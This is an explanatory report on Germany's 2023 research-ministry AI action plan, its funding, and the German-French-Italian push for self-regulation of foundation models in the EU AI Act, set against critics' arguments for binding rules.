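# Bettina Stark-Watzinger's AI action plan and Germany's stance on foundation models in 2023

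## The action plan and the European law under negotiation in 2023

In November 2023 Bettina Stark-Watzinger, Germany's minister of education and research and a member of the liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP), published an action plan for artificial intelligence. In one chapter her ministry called for "innovation-friendly" regulation. That same month, Germany, France and Italy tried to keep binding rules for foundation models out of the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, then in its last weeks of negotiation. The plan and Germany's position on the AI Act came from the same coalition government and used similar language, but Stark-Watzinger's ministry did not negotiate the law, and most of her plan concerns research funding.

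A foundation model is a large AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. The best-known example is the model behind ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. The same model may write advertising copy for one customer and sort job applications for another, and its developer seldom knows in advance who will use it or for what.

The AI Act regulates AI according to how it is used. The research ministry (BMBF) explains in its plan that, under the draft, the duties on an AI system grow with the risk it poses to safety and fundamental rights. Uses that carry too much risk are illegal. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2024), an expert network that the ministry funds, gives two examples from the final law: scoring people's social behaviour with data from unrelated contexts, and identifying people by their biometric features in real time, with exceptions for counter-terrorism.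 High-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices, need careful testing before they go into operation and further checks during their lifetime. Requirements for low-risk systems are voluntary. A foundation model has no obvious place in this scheme, because when it is released nobody has decided whether it will be used in a medical device or a shopping assistant.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. The Council, in which the ministers of the member states sit, and the European Parliament then had to agree on it. The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. The German federal government reports that Germany voted in favour but added a statement that the text still had room for improvement (Bundesregierung, 2023). By the time the Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, generative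 AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) had become the main subject of the debate. Negotiators for the three institutions then began the trilogue, the closed talks in which they settle on a single text.

The Council and the European Parliament started far apart on generative AI, according to a motion by Germany's conservative opposition, the CDU/CSU, summarised by the Bundestag's digital affairs committee in *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023). The Council had wanted to leave generative AI largely out of the Act for the time being and have the Commission first assess the consequences and hold a consultation. The Parliament wanted rules for it in the Act itself. The negotiators hoped to finish by the end of 2023, which gave them about half a year. In late August the German government (Bundesregierung) told members of the Left party that it considered it wrong to class all generative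 AI as high-risk and was still examining which requirements would suit such systems.

### Who spoke for Germany

The government was a coalition of the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the FDP under the SPD chancellor Olaf Scholz. Accounts differ on which ministries led on the AI Act. The committee's summary of the CDU/CSU motion lists three, the ministries for digital affairs, economy and justice. The government named only two in *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland* (2024), stating that the economy and justice ministries were still jointly in charge. The CDU/CSU's question in the same document cites an earlier, fuller government answer, according to which the economy and justice ministries led on the negotiations and the ministry for digital affairs and transport presented the agreed German position in the Council.

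The CDU/CSU's Bundestag motion describes and criticises this split among the ministries. It blames disagreement inside the government for the failure of the digital minister, Volker Wissing, to press for innovation in the Council. Germany had two lead ministries and a third that represented them in Brussels. Robert Habeck, a Green, ran the economy ministry, while Wissing and the justice minister, Marco Buschmann, belonged to Stark-Watzinger's party, the FDP. Her own ministry was not one of the three.

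Mario Brandenburg, one of Stark-Watzinger's parliamentary state secretaries (members of parliament who assist a minister), told the Bundestag's research committee on 29 November 2023 that her ministry provided input to the negotiations but did not lead them. According to the verbatim record, the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 61. Sitzung* (2023), he added that only the people then negotiating knew whether there would be an AI Act at all. He also endorsed the joint paper of Germany, France and Italy in full, so the ministry did have a view on foundation models, but it could press that view only inside the government.

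### What the plan contains

Stark-Watzinger announced the key points of the plan on 23 August 2023, when her ministry put only a short summary online. The full text followed on 7 November. The CDU/CSU asked why she had publicly presented a summary before anyone could read the plan itself. The ministry replied on the government's behalf, in the Bundesregierung's *Veröffentlichung, Umsetzung und Einordnung des Künstliche Intelligenz Aktionsplans* (2023), that it had wanted to start discussing its ideas with interested groups early.

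In her foreword, the minister called AI a key technology, perhaps the central one of the century, and wrote that regulation or bans alone would not help Germany. Her aim was "technological sovereignty", meaning that Germany must itself be able to develop and use AI systems according to its own ideas. Germany had had a national AI strategy since 2018, and she offered new measures within her ministry's area of responsibility rather than a new strategy.

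The BMBF counted 50 measures already under way, announced at least 20 more, and arranged them in eleven fields of action. Four cover what it called infrastructure: the research base, new lines of research, computing and data, and skills. Another four cover the use of AI in business, health care, science and society, and education. The remaining three are European and international cooperation, public debate, and regulation. For each field, the ministry described where Germany stood, what it wanted to achieve and what it would contribute itself. Many of the goals are not easy to check, but a few are, such as overtaking Britain in AI publications and doubling the number of German AI patents.

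The plan rested on the view that Germany was strong in AI research but weak in AI business. The ministry ranked Germany among the top five or six countries for AI publications and citations. Yet only 15 percent of German companies used AI, and private AI investment in Germany was $2.35bn in 2022, about a twentieth of the $47.36bn invested in the United States. Of the 36 most significant machine-learning systems released worldwide that year, two were German.

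The ministry credited Germany with helping to drive the development of foundation models and named Luminous, a language model from the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha, and the image generator Stable Diffusion as competitive products. It conceded that the United States dominated overall, but wanted Germany to become one of the leading players in large generative models, especially multimodal ones, which handle several kinds of data such as text and images. The ministry also wanted Germany and Europe to develop a "significant share" of all large models, but gave no figure.

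The ministry listed smaller contributions under these goals, including a new funding line for flexible, resilient and efficient machine-learning models and €61m a year for its AI competence centres, a group of research institutes. The foundation models it committed to were for scientific work on the Earth, the environment, energy and climate, and large research institutions would develop them. None of this amounts to a German rival to ChatGPT, and the ministry was not sure that Germany should pursue one. It counted false statements, poor logic and mathematics, and a huge need for data and energy among the systematic limits of large models. It wanted German researchers to concentrate on hybrid systems, which combine statistical learning with other AI methods, and on small models that need less data and power.

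Computing power was the more tangible offer. The ministry planned to start up JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, at the end of 2024, with new machines in Munich and Stuttgart to follow, and to give start-ups better access to public computers. Brandenburg told the committee that Germany had capacity, but not always in the right place. Start-ups could use public machines to test early models after the research stage, before they had a commercial product, which is as far as EU state aid rules allow. That way, they would not have to turn to the big American cloud companies. It is hard to tell how much computing this would provide. The ministry cited a call by the non-profit group LAION and others for data centres with at least 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train large models, but set no comparable target.

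The 150 AI professorships, one of the plan's best-known figures, already existed. The August summary had listed them under what was new, so the CDU/CSU took them for 150 additional posts and asked where and when they would be created. The federal government answered that universities had created all 150 since the 2018 strategy, with the ministry's support. The strategy had originally called for 100. In the full November text, the ministry moved the professorships to a list of existing resources that it meant to use and strengthen.

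### The money

The ministry promised to invest more than €1.6bn in AI during the parliamentary term, which was due to run from autumn 2021 to autumn 2025. Its plan contains this series of annual budgets:

| Year | AI budget of the research ministry (€m) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 17.4 | actual |
| 2018 | 20.5 | actual |
| 2019 | 41.9 | actual |
| 2020 | 85.7 | actual |
| 2021 | 120.2 | actual |
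| 2022 | 280.4 | actual |
| 2023 | 427.2 | planned |
| 2024 | 483.3 | planned |

The budget for 2023 was more than twenty times that of 2017, but part of the growth comes from a change in counting. Until 2022 the ministry reported only its share of the extra money that the government had set aside for the AI strategy. For the action plan it also counted projects with a clear connection to AI that it paid for from other funds. The government acknowledged that this makes the figures for 2022 only partly comparable with those from 2023 onward, but it did not estimate how much of the €147m increase between 2022 and 2023 the change explains. The ministry's budget for 2024 also included €232.8m for AI, equal to nearly half of the planned total, from a stimulus package that the previous government had adopted in 2020.

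The budgets for 2022, 2023 and 2024 add up to €1,190.9m, which leaves about €409m of the promised €1.6bn unexplained, a gap the CDU/CSU also noticed. Counting all of 2021 would still leave €289m unexplained, and the coalition took office only that December. The federal government said the total consisted of money already paid out, money tied up in specific projects, and provisional authorisations in the draft budget for 2024, some of which allow a ministry to make commitments that fall due in later years. It made the whole sum subject to the availability of funds and could not yet give a figure for 2025. The promise must have depended to a large extent on 2025, a year for which Germany had no budget. When Petra Sitte of the Left party asked in committee what the ministry was planning for 2024 and 2025, Brandenburg gave no figure.

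The Bundesregierung's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Hochschulbildung* (2024), a reply from August 2024, puts the ministry's AI funding at about €280m for 2022 and over €405m for 2023. The 2023 figure is about €22m, or 5 percent, below the plan. The ministry wrote that it had "made available" these sums, which does not necessarily mean that it spent them. But the 2022 figure matches the actual spending in the table above, so the 2023 figure probably reflects actual spending too. For 2024 the ministry stated only that it intended to maintain the high level of funding, and it repeated the promise of €1.6bn. Stark-Watzinger left office three months after the reply, before 2025 began.

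### How politicians and industry received it

The KI Bundesverband (2023), the association of German AI companies, welcomed the plan on the day of its presentation in August. It strongly supported the plan's goals on infrastructure, access to data and university spin-offs, and was pleased that the ministry wanted to invest more at a time when money for digital policy was chronically short.

By the committee meeting of 29 November, opinions on the plan had divided, mostly along party lines. Holger Mann of the SPD called it a good further development and pointed out that the coalition had multiplied the funding within half a term. Anna Christmann of the Greens welcomed the move from a very general strategy to concrete action, and urged the ministry not to neglect basic research. Stephan Seiter of the FDP praised the plan's range, from basic research to commercial use.

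Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU disagreed with all of them. He dismissed the plan as "hot air" and a simulation of government work, and quoted a headline in the trade publication Research.Table that described it as a list of old projects. The one new thing he had found in Brandenburg's presentation was the funding line for generative AI, and he suggested that the committee discuss that. In his view, the year's good news had come from private money. The retail company Schwarz Gruppe was investing €2bn in AI in Heilbronn, and investors had backed Aleph Alpha with €500m. He wanted data centres for start-ups and smaller firms, less restrictive data protection, and a state that buys from young AI companies. Christmann replied that the previous government, led by the CDU/CSU, had promised €5bn for AI but spent only a little over €1bn of it.

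The government's answers support much of Jarzombek's criticism. By the ministry's count, ongoing measures outnumbered new ones by more than two to one. The funding for the national supercomputing centres, through which the ministry was acquiring JUPITER, dated from 2017. In early November, two of the new programmes, one for AI modelled on the brain and one for young researchers in digital health, had neither a budget nor a starting date. The CDU/CSU had also asked how much each of the ministry's budget lines had available for new AI projects in 2024. The sums the government named total about €15m, though new projects usually cost little in their first year. It had no new projects planned for most of the other lines.

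The description "hot air" still goes too far, because in September 2023, between the summary and the full text, the ministry published the rules for two new funding programmes, one for machine-learning models and one for research groups led by women. Brandenburg told the committee that the first filled a gap, since older programmes dealt with more traditional kinds of AI, such as recommendation systems, and did not cover the robustness of generative models. He did not respond directly to the charge that the rest was old. When Marc Jongen of the far-right AfD asked how the ministry would reach its goals while other ministries cut their AI budgets, Brandenburg talked about steps the state could take without much new money, namely acting as a customer, managing its computers better and opening up its research data.

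Jongen also complained, attributing the point to the AI industry association, that Germany still had no response across all its ministries to the rapid development of AI. Without one, he argued, the plan would remain piecemeal. Brandenburg and his ministry hardly disagreed. He had opened the session by explaining that the plan was not meant to be the government's new AI strategy. In the plan, the BMBF wrote that it was going first in the hope of developing the government's strategy further with the other ministries.

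## The government's case for regulating uses instead of models

Regulation was the field of action in which the research ministry (BMBF) could do least by itself. The ministry began the plan's two pages on the subject, chapter 4.3, by saying that anyone who wants AI to benefit society must study its risks and take measures against them, including regulation. It expected Germans' acceptance of AI to depend largely on whether the law could control harmful or unethical effects. But it also feared overregulation, by which it meant red tape, bans, and requirements that companies can hardly meet for technical or organisational reasons. It argued that too many restrictions would leave AI's potential unused and let Germany fall behind countries it called "more carefree".

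### The research ministry's demands

The ministry welcomed the risk-based approach of the draft AI Act in principle. It wanted the law to regulate the use of AI but not research, take account of what is technically possible, and leave room for small companies and start-ups. It also wanted scientists to help write the technical standards and to work closely with the bodies that would test and certify AI systems.

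The draft required high-risk applications to be transparent, robust, reliable and verifiable, and engineers first have to turn such words into technical solutions and standards. In an earlier chapter, on research, the ministry argued that a requirement nobody can meet technically amounts to a ban, and that too much bureaucracy can have a similar effect. Nobody can fully trace why a large neural network gives a particular answer, so a strict duty to explain every decision would shut such networks out of hospitals and personnel departments, however accurate they were. The ministry's argument is sound as a point about how to word rules for high-risk uses, but it does not settle whether the developers of foundation models should have duties too.

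Research is also harder to separate from use than the chapter suggests. The ministry backed the European Parliament's position that the law should not cover the use of AI for scientific research. In the summer, the Left party had pointed out that OpenAI described ChatGPT as a research prototype while offering it to the public. The federal government replied that it could examine only later in the negotiations whether the exemption should end once a system becomes commercial. Petra Sitte of the Left raised the problem again in the research committee on 29 November, arguing that companies could escape regulation by running joint projects with scientists. Brandenburg, the parliamentary state secretary, wanted to wait for the final text of the law.

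Chapter 4.3 of the action plan, published on 7 November, contains no proposal on foundation models. Nothing in the plan indicated that Germany was about to oppose binding rules for them.

### Extinction and the call for a pause

In chapter 4.3, the ministry cited three texts on catastrophic risk from the spring of 2023. A statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, called for a pause in training the most powerful models. An essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for shutting down such development altogether. The ministry used the texts to show that calls for control had grown louder and did not discuss whether their claims were right.

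In the plan's introduction, the ministry wrote that "extreme or doom scenarios" must not guide policy and that the debate about risk needs a scientific and empirical basis. It promised to support research that identifies and assesses specific risks case by case. Stark-Watzinger wrote in her foreword that the extreme views of AI, as a cure-all or as a danger to humanity, regularly received the most attention.

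Asking for evidence is reasonable, but it gives more weight to risks that have already caused measurable harm than to risks from systems that do not exist yet. The ministry did not argue that risks from future systems are unlikely, and none of the three contributions it promised in chapter 4.3 addresses them. It promised to argue for innovation-friendly rules in discussions among the ministries, support the exemption for research, and advise on Germany's roadmap for AI standards.

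The rest of the government took a similar position abroad. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November, mainly to discuss severe risks from the most advanced models. The Bundestag digital affairs committee's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023) records that the German delegation worked to give the opportunities of AI more space at the summit. Anna Christmann of the economy ministry added that governments must also watch the effects of models already in use.

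### The minister and her state secretary

Stark-Watzinger's remarks on the AI Act were general. On 23 January 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the law, she gave the opening speech at a workshop in Brussels. The FDP's *EU in die KI-Spitzenposition bringen* (2024) reports that she saw a real danger of AI acting as a "booster" for false news, surveillance and cybercrime, and said this danger needed careful control. She praised the world's first AI law as an important success for transparency, safety and reliability. But she said Europe's vision for AI must not end with rulebooks, and she asked for clear, unbureaucratic rules and freedom in research. The party's account does not mention any remarks by her on foundation models.

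Brandenburg, speaking for the ministry, told the research committee on 29 November that regulating foundation models was neither sensible nor useful, according to the Bundestag record. He was also sceptical about judging models by their size, saying that a megabyte was once a lot and is now nothing special, and that legislation is not fast. He preferred a good, practical decision to a quick one, even if the Council presidency was about to change hands.

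The megabyte comparison is a good objection to writing a fixed number into a law that takes years to amend. It is a weaker objection to tiers themselves, because lawmakers can let an authority raise the number as technology advances.

### How the German position formed

In late August the government had criteria for generative AI but no rules. Requirements had to be proportionate, companies had to be able to implement them along the whole value chain, and they must not lead developers in Europe to hold back and wait. By 8 November there was a German statement that addressed foundation models. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP thanked Christmann for it that day in the digital affairs committee, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023). Christmann, a Green member of parliament and the economy ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups under Robert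 Habeck, explained Germany's position on foundation models at both of the committee's November meetings.

The committee was debating a motion by the Left to class all foundation models as high-risk. Funke-Kaiser argued that Europe could then no longer develop such models and that the work would move elsewhere. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU said the classification made no sense within the logic of the AI Act, because one has to assess the specific application. Every other parliamentary group voted against the motion. These arguments are strong against the motion, but Spain, which then held the Council presidency, had proposed a milder two-tier approach. Basic obligations would apply to all foundation models, and stricter ones only to the most powerful.

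On 15 November, Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU asked how the government wanted to regulate foundation models. According to the Bundestag record, Christmann answered that it wanted to separate the application of models from their development and cover applications in the core of the AI Act. For development, it sought rules on transparency and some general information, which she described as close to what the European Parliament had suggested. She also wanted the negotiations to finish soon because companies in Europe needed to know what rules would apply. Two weeks later, Brandenburg gave a less moderate answer and was readier to accept delay.

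The negotiations were deadlocked after France, Germany and Italy opposed the Spanish approach, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that the dispute caused the trilogue to break off for a time. The three governments set out their alternative in the joint paper of 18 November.

### What the joint paper proposed

Italy, France and Germany accept in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* that AI needs comprehensive regulation. They note that the AI Act will complement existing EU laws on data protection, online platforms and terrorist content. Their main claim is that the risks lie in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself". They therefore distinguish models from general-purpose AI systems, which people can use for specific applications. A chatbot,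 for example, is a system built on a model. They think rules for systems fit the risk-based approach better than rules for models.

For foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation". The mandatory part is narrow. Each developer would have to publish a model card for every foundation model, with the information that others need to understand how it works, what it can do and where its limits are. The three governments left the details to good practice among developers and gave examples:

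- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training;
- the intended use and possible limitations;
- the results of studies on bias;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

The remaining duties would come from codes of conduct. These could follow the principles of the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries had just agreed on a code for developers of advanced AI, and the approach to voluntary codes in Article 69 of the draft AI Act. The three governments expected the codes to ensure that information passed from developers to the companies building on their models, and that the models were secure against abuse.

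An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check how developers apply the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should make any suspected violation public. There would be no sanctions at first. A system of sanctions could follow after an observation period if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules and failed to correct the breaches, but only after an analysis of the failures and an assessment of the likely impact.

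The best argument for this sequence is that rules for foundation models were new everywhere, and nobody yet knew how well they worked. The three governments said they opposed writing "un-tested norms" into the law. If lawmakers wait, they can see which failures occur and write rules for those. In the meantime, technical standards can adapt to new developments more easily than a statute can, and model cards would give customers information they might otherwise not get.

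The same governments wrote that legal certainty, clarity and predictability were of the utmost importance, but their proposal is weak on this point. They did not say how long the observation period would last, how many breaches would count as repeated, or what penalties might follow, so a developer could not tell from the paper what it would face in three years. They rejected the two-tier approach in a single sentence that gave no reason.

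### A misleading model card

Suppose a developer releases a language model and states in the model card that it treats male and female job applicants alike, even though the developer's own tests have shown that the model favors men. A software company then uses the model to build a tool that sorts job applications.

If a developer publishes a false model card on the day of release, it has published a card, as the rules require, but has presumably breached the code of conduct. The joint paper does not require any authority to approve the card beforehand. The governance body may check it later but has no stated duty to do so. The three governments did not say whether the body could demand the developer's internal test results or examine the model itself. Without such powers, it could easily miss the false statement.

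The software company is more likely to find the problem, when its customers notice that the tool rejects too many women. It can then report the developer to the governance body. The joint paper provides this channel for companies but does not mention rejected applicants or independent researchers. The authority should then publish the suspicion. This publicity is the only real pressure on the developer in the early years, and it may be strong, since business customers have good reason to avoid a supplier that hides test results.

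If the developer corrects the model card, the matter ends. It would not have to correct the model, because the mandatory duty is to describe the model accurately. If the developer refuses, it pays no fine. The authority records the breach, and if such cases recur, the EU can analyse them and consider a system of sanctions. That system would probably require new legislation, which would be unlikely to apply to a card published years earlier.

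The government argues that job applicants have another protection because tools that sort job applications count as high-risk under the AI Act. The software company would have to test its product or face penalties, which would give the public enforceable rights where the model affects people. How well this works depends largely on whether the company can test a model that it did not build and whose model card it cannot verify.

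### Arguments from industry and the other ministries

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, gave reasons that the joint paper lacks. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a press release of 23 November, its president Ralf Wintergerst called tiered regulation a wrong turn because it replaces the assessment of risk with the size of a model, which he said does not measure risk. Brandenburg had a different objection, that any limit would soon be out of date. Size is a rough guide to risk, because models trained with more computing power can usually do more, including more that is harmful. But a small model trained on dangerous biological data may be riskier than a large one that writes advertisements.

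Wintergerst also argued that a model's provider cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of applications that others build on it. This is probably the best argument for regulating uses, since only the customer can test a finished hiring tool on real applicants. But a developer can test for general abilities, such as writing malicious software, before any customer is involved. The model cards that Bitkom supported in the joint paper would include results from such tests.

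His third concern was that rules of this kind could drive AI companies and experts out of Europe. He cited the EU's data protection law as an example of the lasting uncertainty a badly made regulation can cause, since companies still did not know how to apply parts of it five years after it took effect. Table.Media reported on 17 November that the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had also written to the negotiators against the two-tier approach.

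The opposition CDU/CSU shared the economic concern. Brandl told the committee on 15 November that 73 percent of large models came from the United States and 15 percent from China, with very few from Europe. He thought it more sensible to ask how Europe could produce more models than how to regulate the few it had. These figures are evidence that Europe was far behind, but not that regulation was the cause, since the AI Act was not yet in force.

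Habeck's role is known mostly from his officials' accounts. Christmann, who worked for his ministry and set out the German position in parliament, reported that at the summit in Britain he had pressed for the leaders' summary to mention the opportunities of AI at the start. Daniela Brönstrup, a department head in the ministry, recalled that he had also raised the subject of open-source models, which anyone can download and change. Such models offer openness but can also give attackers a way in. This risk is in tension with the government's position, because once a developer has published such a model, criminals can use it without going through a law-abiding company, and rules for applications will not reach them.

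Volker Wissing, the digital minister, favored international rules. On 13 December, shortly after the political agreement on the AI Act, he told the digital affairs committee that AI needed intelligent regulation, but that Europe should not become the most strictly regulated market. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), he called the G7 code of conduct the right approach because a common code would create equal conditions for companies everywhere and countries could control the security risks of AI only together. Wissing said he had proposed the code to the other G7 digital ministers himself, partly to prepare for the talks on the AI Act. A code that American developers follow would reach more of the leading models than German rules, but the G7 does not include China, the second-largest producer by Brandl's count.

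Brandl liked Wissing's position but doubted that it had influenced the negotiations, because the officials from the economy and justice ministries who had just reported to the committee had not mentioned it. Wissing disagreed and said the government had spoken with one voice.

### France and Italy

France and Italy gave no separate reasons in the joint paper. All three governments shared an industrial aim. They wanted European companies to emerge that could "carry our voice and values" in the global race for AI. France, like Germany, had a start-up building its own large models, the Paris company Mistral. Italy had no developer of similar prominence, so the wish to protect a national developer explains its signature less well. Wissing said only that Italy, like France, held almost the same position as Germany.

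In the committee on 15 November, the independent member Joana Cotar confronted Christmann with an accusation by Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist chosen at the British summit to lead its expert panel. Bengio feared that Germany, France and others were undermining the AI Act to support national champions such as Aleph Alpha. Christmann rejected the charge of obstruction, saying that Germany was trying to move the talks forward, but she added that it wanted the best conditions for those who develop AI models in Europe.

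A qualified majority in the Council requires member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population, and France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half of it. They formally needed one more state to block a decision. On 21 November, Table.Media expected no qualified majority for statutory rules on foundation models.

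## The critics' case for binding rules on foundation models

The European Parliament's negotiators rejected the joint paper within days. The shadow rapporteurs, who handle a law for their political groups, did not hold the meeting they had planned for 20 November. Spain said only that it appreciated the contribution and would keep looking for an agreement, Table.Media reported. Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) quotes one shadow rapporteur, the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky, as saying that self-regulation did "not sufficiently reply to the concerns" about such powerful systems. He wanted transparent, lasting rules that still gave the technology room to develop in Europe, and thought the Parliament's text provided them. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, argued instead that Europe had to regulate applications, not the technology, if it wanted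 to compete at the top level.

### Flaws that spread from the model

Critics mainly argued that a flaw in a foundation model can reach every product built on it. If a model favours men, a hundred companies that build hiring tools on it may inherit the bias, and each has to discover it separately. Jascha Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, warned that security gaps and discriminatory biases could spread this way into health care, education and decisions about credit.

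Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, wanted rules for both foundation models and their applications. At a press briefing on 7 December, during the final negotiations, she compared a foundation model to a mountain spring contaminated with lead. She said it makes little sense to force every household to install a filter and leave the spring as it is. The Science Media Center Germany published the transcript as *AI Act – aktueller Stand und Ausblick* (2023).

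Bitkom, among others, argued that a provider cannot foresee what others will do with its model. Wachter found this defence strange. She said that if a technology has so many uses that nobody can estimate the risks, it must be high-risk by definition. Her conclusion goes too far, since nobody can foresee every use of an ordinary computer either, and most uses are harmless. But the defence does not cover bias that is already in the model before anyone uses it.

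Rules for products such as hiring tools or medical devices do nothing about people who misuse a model directly. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), gave computer viruses and help with biological or chemical attacks as examples of such misuse. At the same briefing, he called for mandatory measures to reduce these risks, even for models below the top level. He wanted to forbid developers to release the most powerful models as open source, because users can easily remove the safeguards once they have downloaded a model. He admitted that this demand might be unpopular.

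### What a small company can find out and repair

A company that rents access to a model usually sees only its inputs and outputs. Wachter compared testing under these conditions to questioning the doorman of a house instead of going inside. A tester who asks for bomb-making instructions and gets them has found one problem but cannot examine the rest of the model. She therefore objected to relying on red-teaming, which the three governments had suggested as one source of information for model cards, and wanted deeper audits as well. Hacker proposed giving independent researchers a right of access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms, though he saw a risk that someone might use this access to copy a model.

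The defenders answered with model cards and codes of conduct under which developers would pass information to their customers. This meets part of the objection, because if a card accurately describes a bias, a small company can choose a different model or limit what its own product does. But the company still cannot examine a model that it only rents, and can do little more than filter the model's answers.

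Even a model's developer may be unable to fix every flaw. Hacker recalled a senior OpenAI representative saying that the company did not fully understand its own models. Lawmakers can therefore require developers to test their models, disclose the results and reduce the risks they find, but can hardly require them to make a faultless one.

Legal responsibility was also unclear. In the Bundestag's digital affairs committee on 8 November, Petra Sitte of the Left asked the government when responsibility for a system such as ChatGPT passes from the provider to the user. Christmann, answering for the economy ministry, had two minutes at the end for the remaining questions and, according to the Bundestag record, did not answer this one.

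### Promises without penalties

Hacker cited Twitter as a company that had dropped a promise. It had joined an EU code of conduct against disinformation, then left under Elon Musk. Wachter used the legal term *lex imperfecta*, meaning a law that nobody can enforce, and said the only incentive such a law creates is to ignore it. Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions.

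He also wrote that the joint paper provided for no external check and no sanctioning mechanism. That is too harsh, because the three governments wanted a governance body, public notice of suspected violations and possibly sanctions later. The comparison with Twitter is not exact either, since the disinformation code was voluntary and the governments described theirs as mandatory. But a developer that abandoned the governments' code in its first years would have risked little more than bad publicity, which Twitter had shown does not deter every owner.

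In late November, Wissing proposed leaving the regulation of AI models to standard-setting bodies, as Table.Media's *Wissing* reports. Wachter objected to relying on standards because industry writes most of them. She said only two civil society organisations took part in the work on standards for the AI Act, and they could observe but not vote. Developers would then largely certify their own compliance. As a counterweight, she supported the Parliament's June 2023 proposal to let citizens, and perhaps organisations acting for them, complain about companies that break the rules.

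### Who bears the cost

The three governments expected light rules to help European developers. Hacker thought such rules would burden more European companies than they helped. He said Europe had only a handful of companies that developed foundation models, and far more that built on such models or used other kinds of AI, for instance to detect cancer. If developers have few duties, the companies that use their models must do more of the work, and they cannot be sure of the models' quality. Bareis likewise expected the costs of compliance and liability to fall on thousands of smaller companies and public agencies.

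Some business groups agreed. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), an open letter, lists the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses, among those who advised regulating foundation models. The German chambers of commerce (DIHK) wanted developers to keep some responsibility but warned against overregulation at the start of the value chain. They insisted that the G7 code, which Wissing favoured, must not replace transparency requirements for foundation models.

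The KI Bundesverband, the association of AI companies that had welcomed the action plan in August, was also looking for a compromise by late autumn. In June its representative Daniel Abbou had signed the *Open Letter EU AI Act* (2023), in which European businesses asked lawmakers to revise the draft. On 30 November the association, writing under its English name, German AI Association (2023), welcomed efforts to find a middle way between the joint paper and the Parliament's position.

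The defenders worried most about what binding rules would cost a start-up. Hacker cited a new study by the Future Society, a non-profit, which estimated that developing a top model cost about €60m and that complying with the Parliament's rules would make up about 1 percent of that, or €600,000. He thought Aleph Alpha and Mistral could afford this, because the rules mostly demanded what good developers did anyway. The estimate applies to models trained with at least 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. For a start-up with a much smaller model, the same paperwork would take a larger share of the budget, which is an argument for Spain's two-tier approach, with its lighter duties for most models.

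According to Brussels Signal, the three governments also feared that a code binding only the large, mostly American providers would make smaller European ones look less trustworthy and lose customers. Brussels Signal attributes the idea of a limited code to the Parliament, whereas the German AI Association described the Parliament's position as obligations for all developers. The worry is reasonable, but it counts against the governments' own proposal. If customers prefer a supplier that has to follow rules, they should have an even stronger preference for one that faces penalties for breaking them, so Aleph Alpha would have had something to gain from a stricter law.

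The defenders objected to separating the two tiers by size because size does not measure risk. The critics largely accepted this. Wachter said that small models could be dangerous too, and she would have preferred to look directly at systemic risks such as mass discrimination. Hacker wanted to use computing power for the time being because researchers still had no good way to measure how dangerous a model is. Spain had considered treating the number of calculations only as a presumption, so that authorities could add a smaller model to the strict tier. Its first idea was a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Hacker preferred one a hundred times lower because he believed the Spanish threshold was too high to cover even GPT-4, one of the most powerful models of the day.

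Hacker shared the governments' wish for European models. He feared that a future American president might threaten to cut off access to American ones to extract political concessions. But he wanted Europe to invest in its own models instead of lowering requirements. Germany had failed even to support LEAM, an initiative for large European AI models that would have needed €200m to €300m, and he thought a European programme should have a budget of several billion.

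### The Left's motion and the divided Greens

In the Bundestag, the Left made the most far-reaching demand. Its motion, which parliament first debated in July 2023, asked the government to have foundation models and general-purpose AI treated like high-risk systems. A supervisory authority would check all such systems before they reached the market. The Left cited the rapid spread of generative AI and the danger of discrimination against vulnerable groups, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023). Sitte told the committee on 8 November that the government was representing the single market very well in Brussels, but fundamental rights, democracy and the environment less well.

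Every other group voted against the motion, for different reasons. The CDU/CSU wanted to assess specific applications, and the FDP feared that development would leave Europe. Barbara Benkstein of the AfD objected to costs that could keep small companies and start-ups out of the market, and to a new supervisory authority. Parsa Marvi of the SPD agreed with several of the demands but thought the motion as a whole was not mature enough.

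The vote is therefore a poor measure of support for milder rules. Marvi himself wanted the AI Act to protect copyright and to make developers disclose the protected works in their training data. The disclosure duty would bind developers regardless of how their models were later used. Christmann regarded copyright as separate from the AI Act and pointed to a review of the EU's copyright directive in 2026.

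Tabea Rößner, the Green chair of the committee, also agreed with parts of the motion. In a plenary debate that autumn, she had called demands for deregulation "anachronistic" and argued that common standards give companies legal certainty, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung*. In committee, she supported the proposals of the Greens in the European Parliament, which took a risk-based approach similar to the Digital Services Act's. But she thought classing every foundation model as high-risk went too far, and wanted a balanced rule flexible enough to adapt to future developments.

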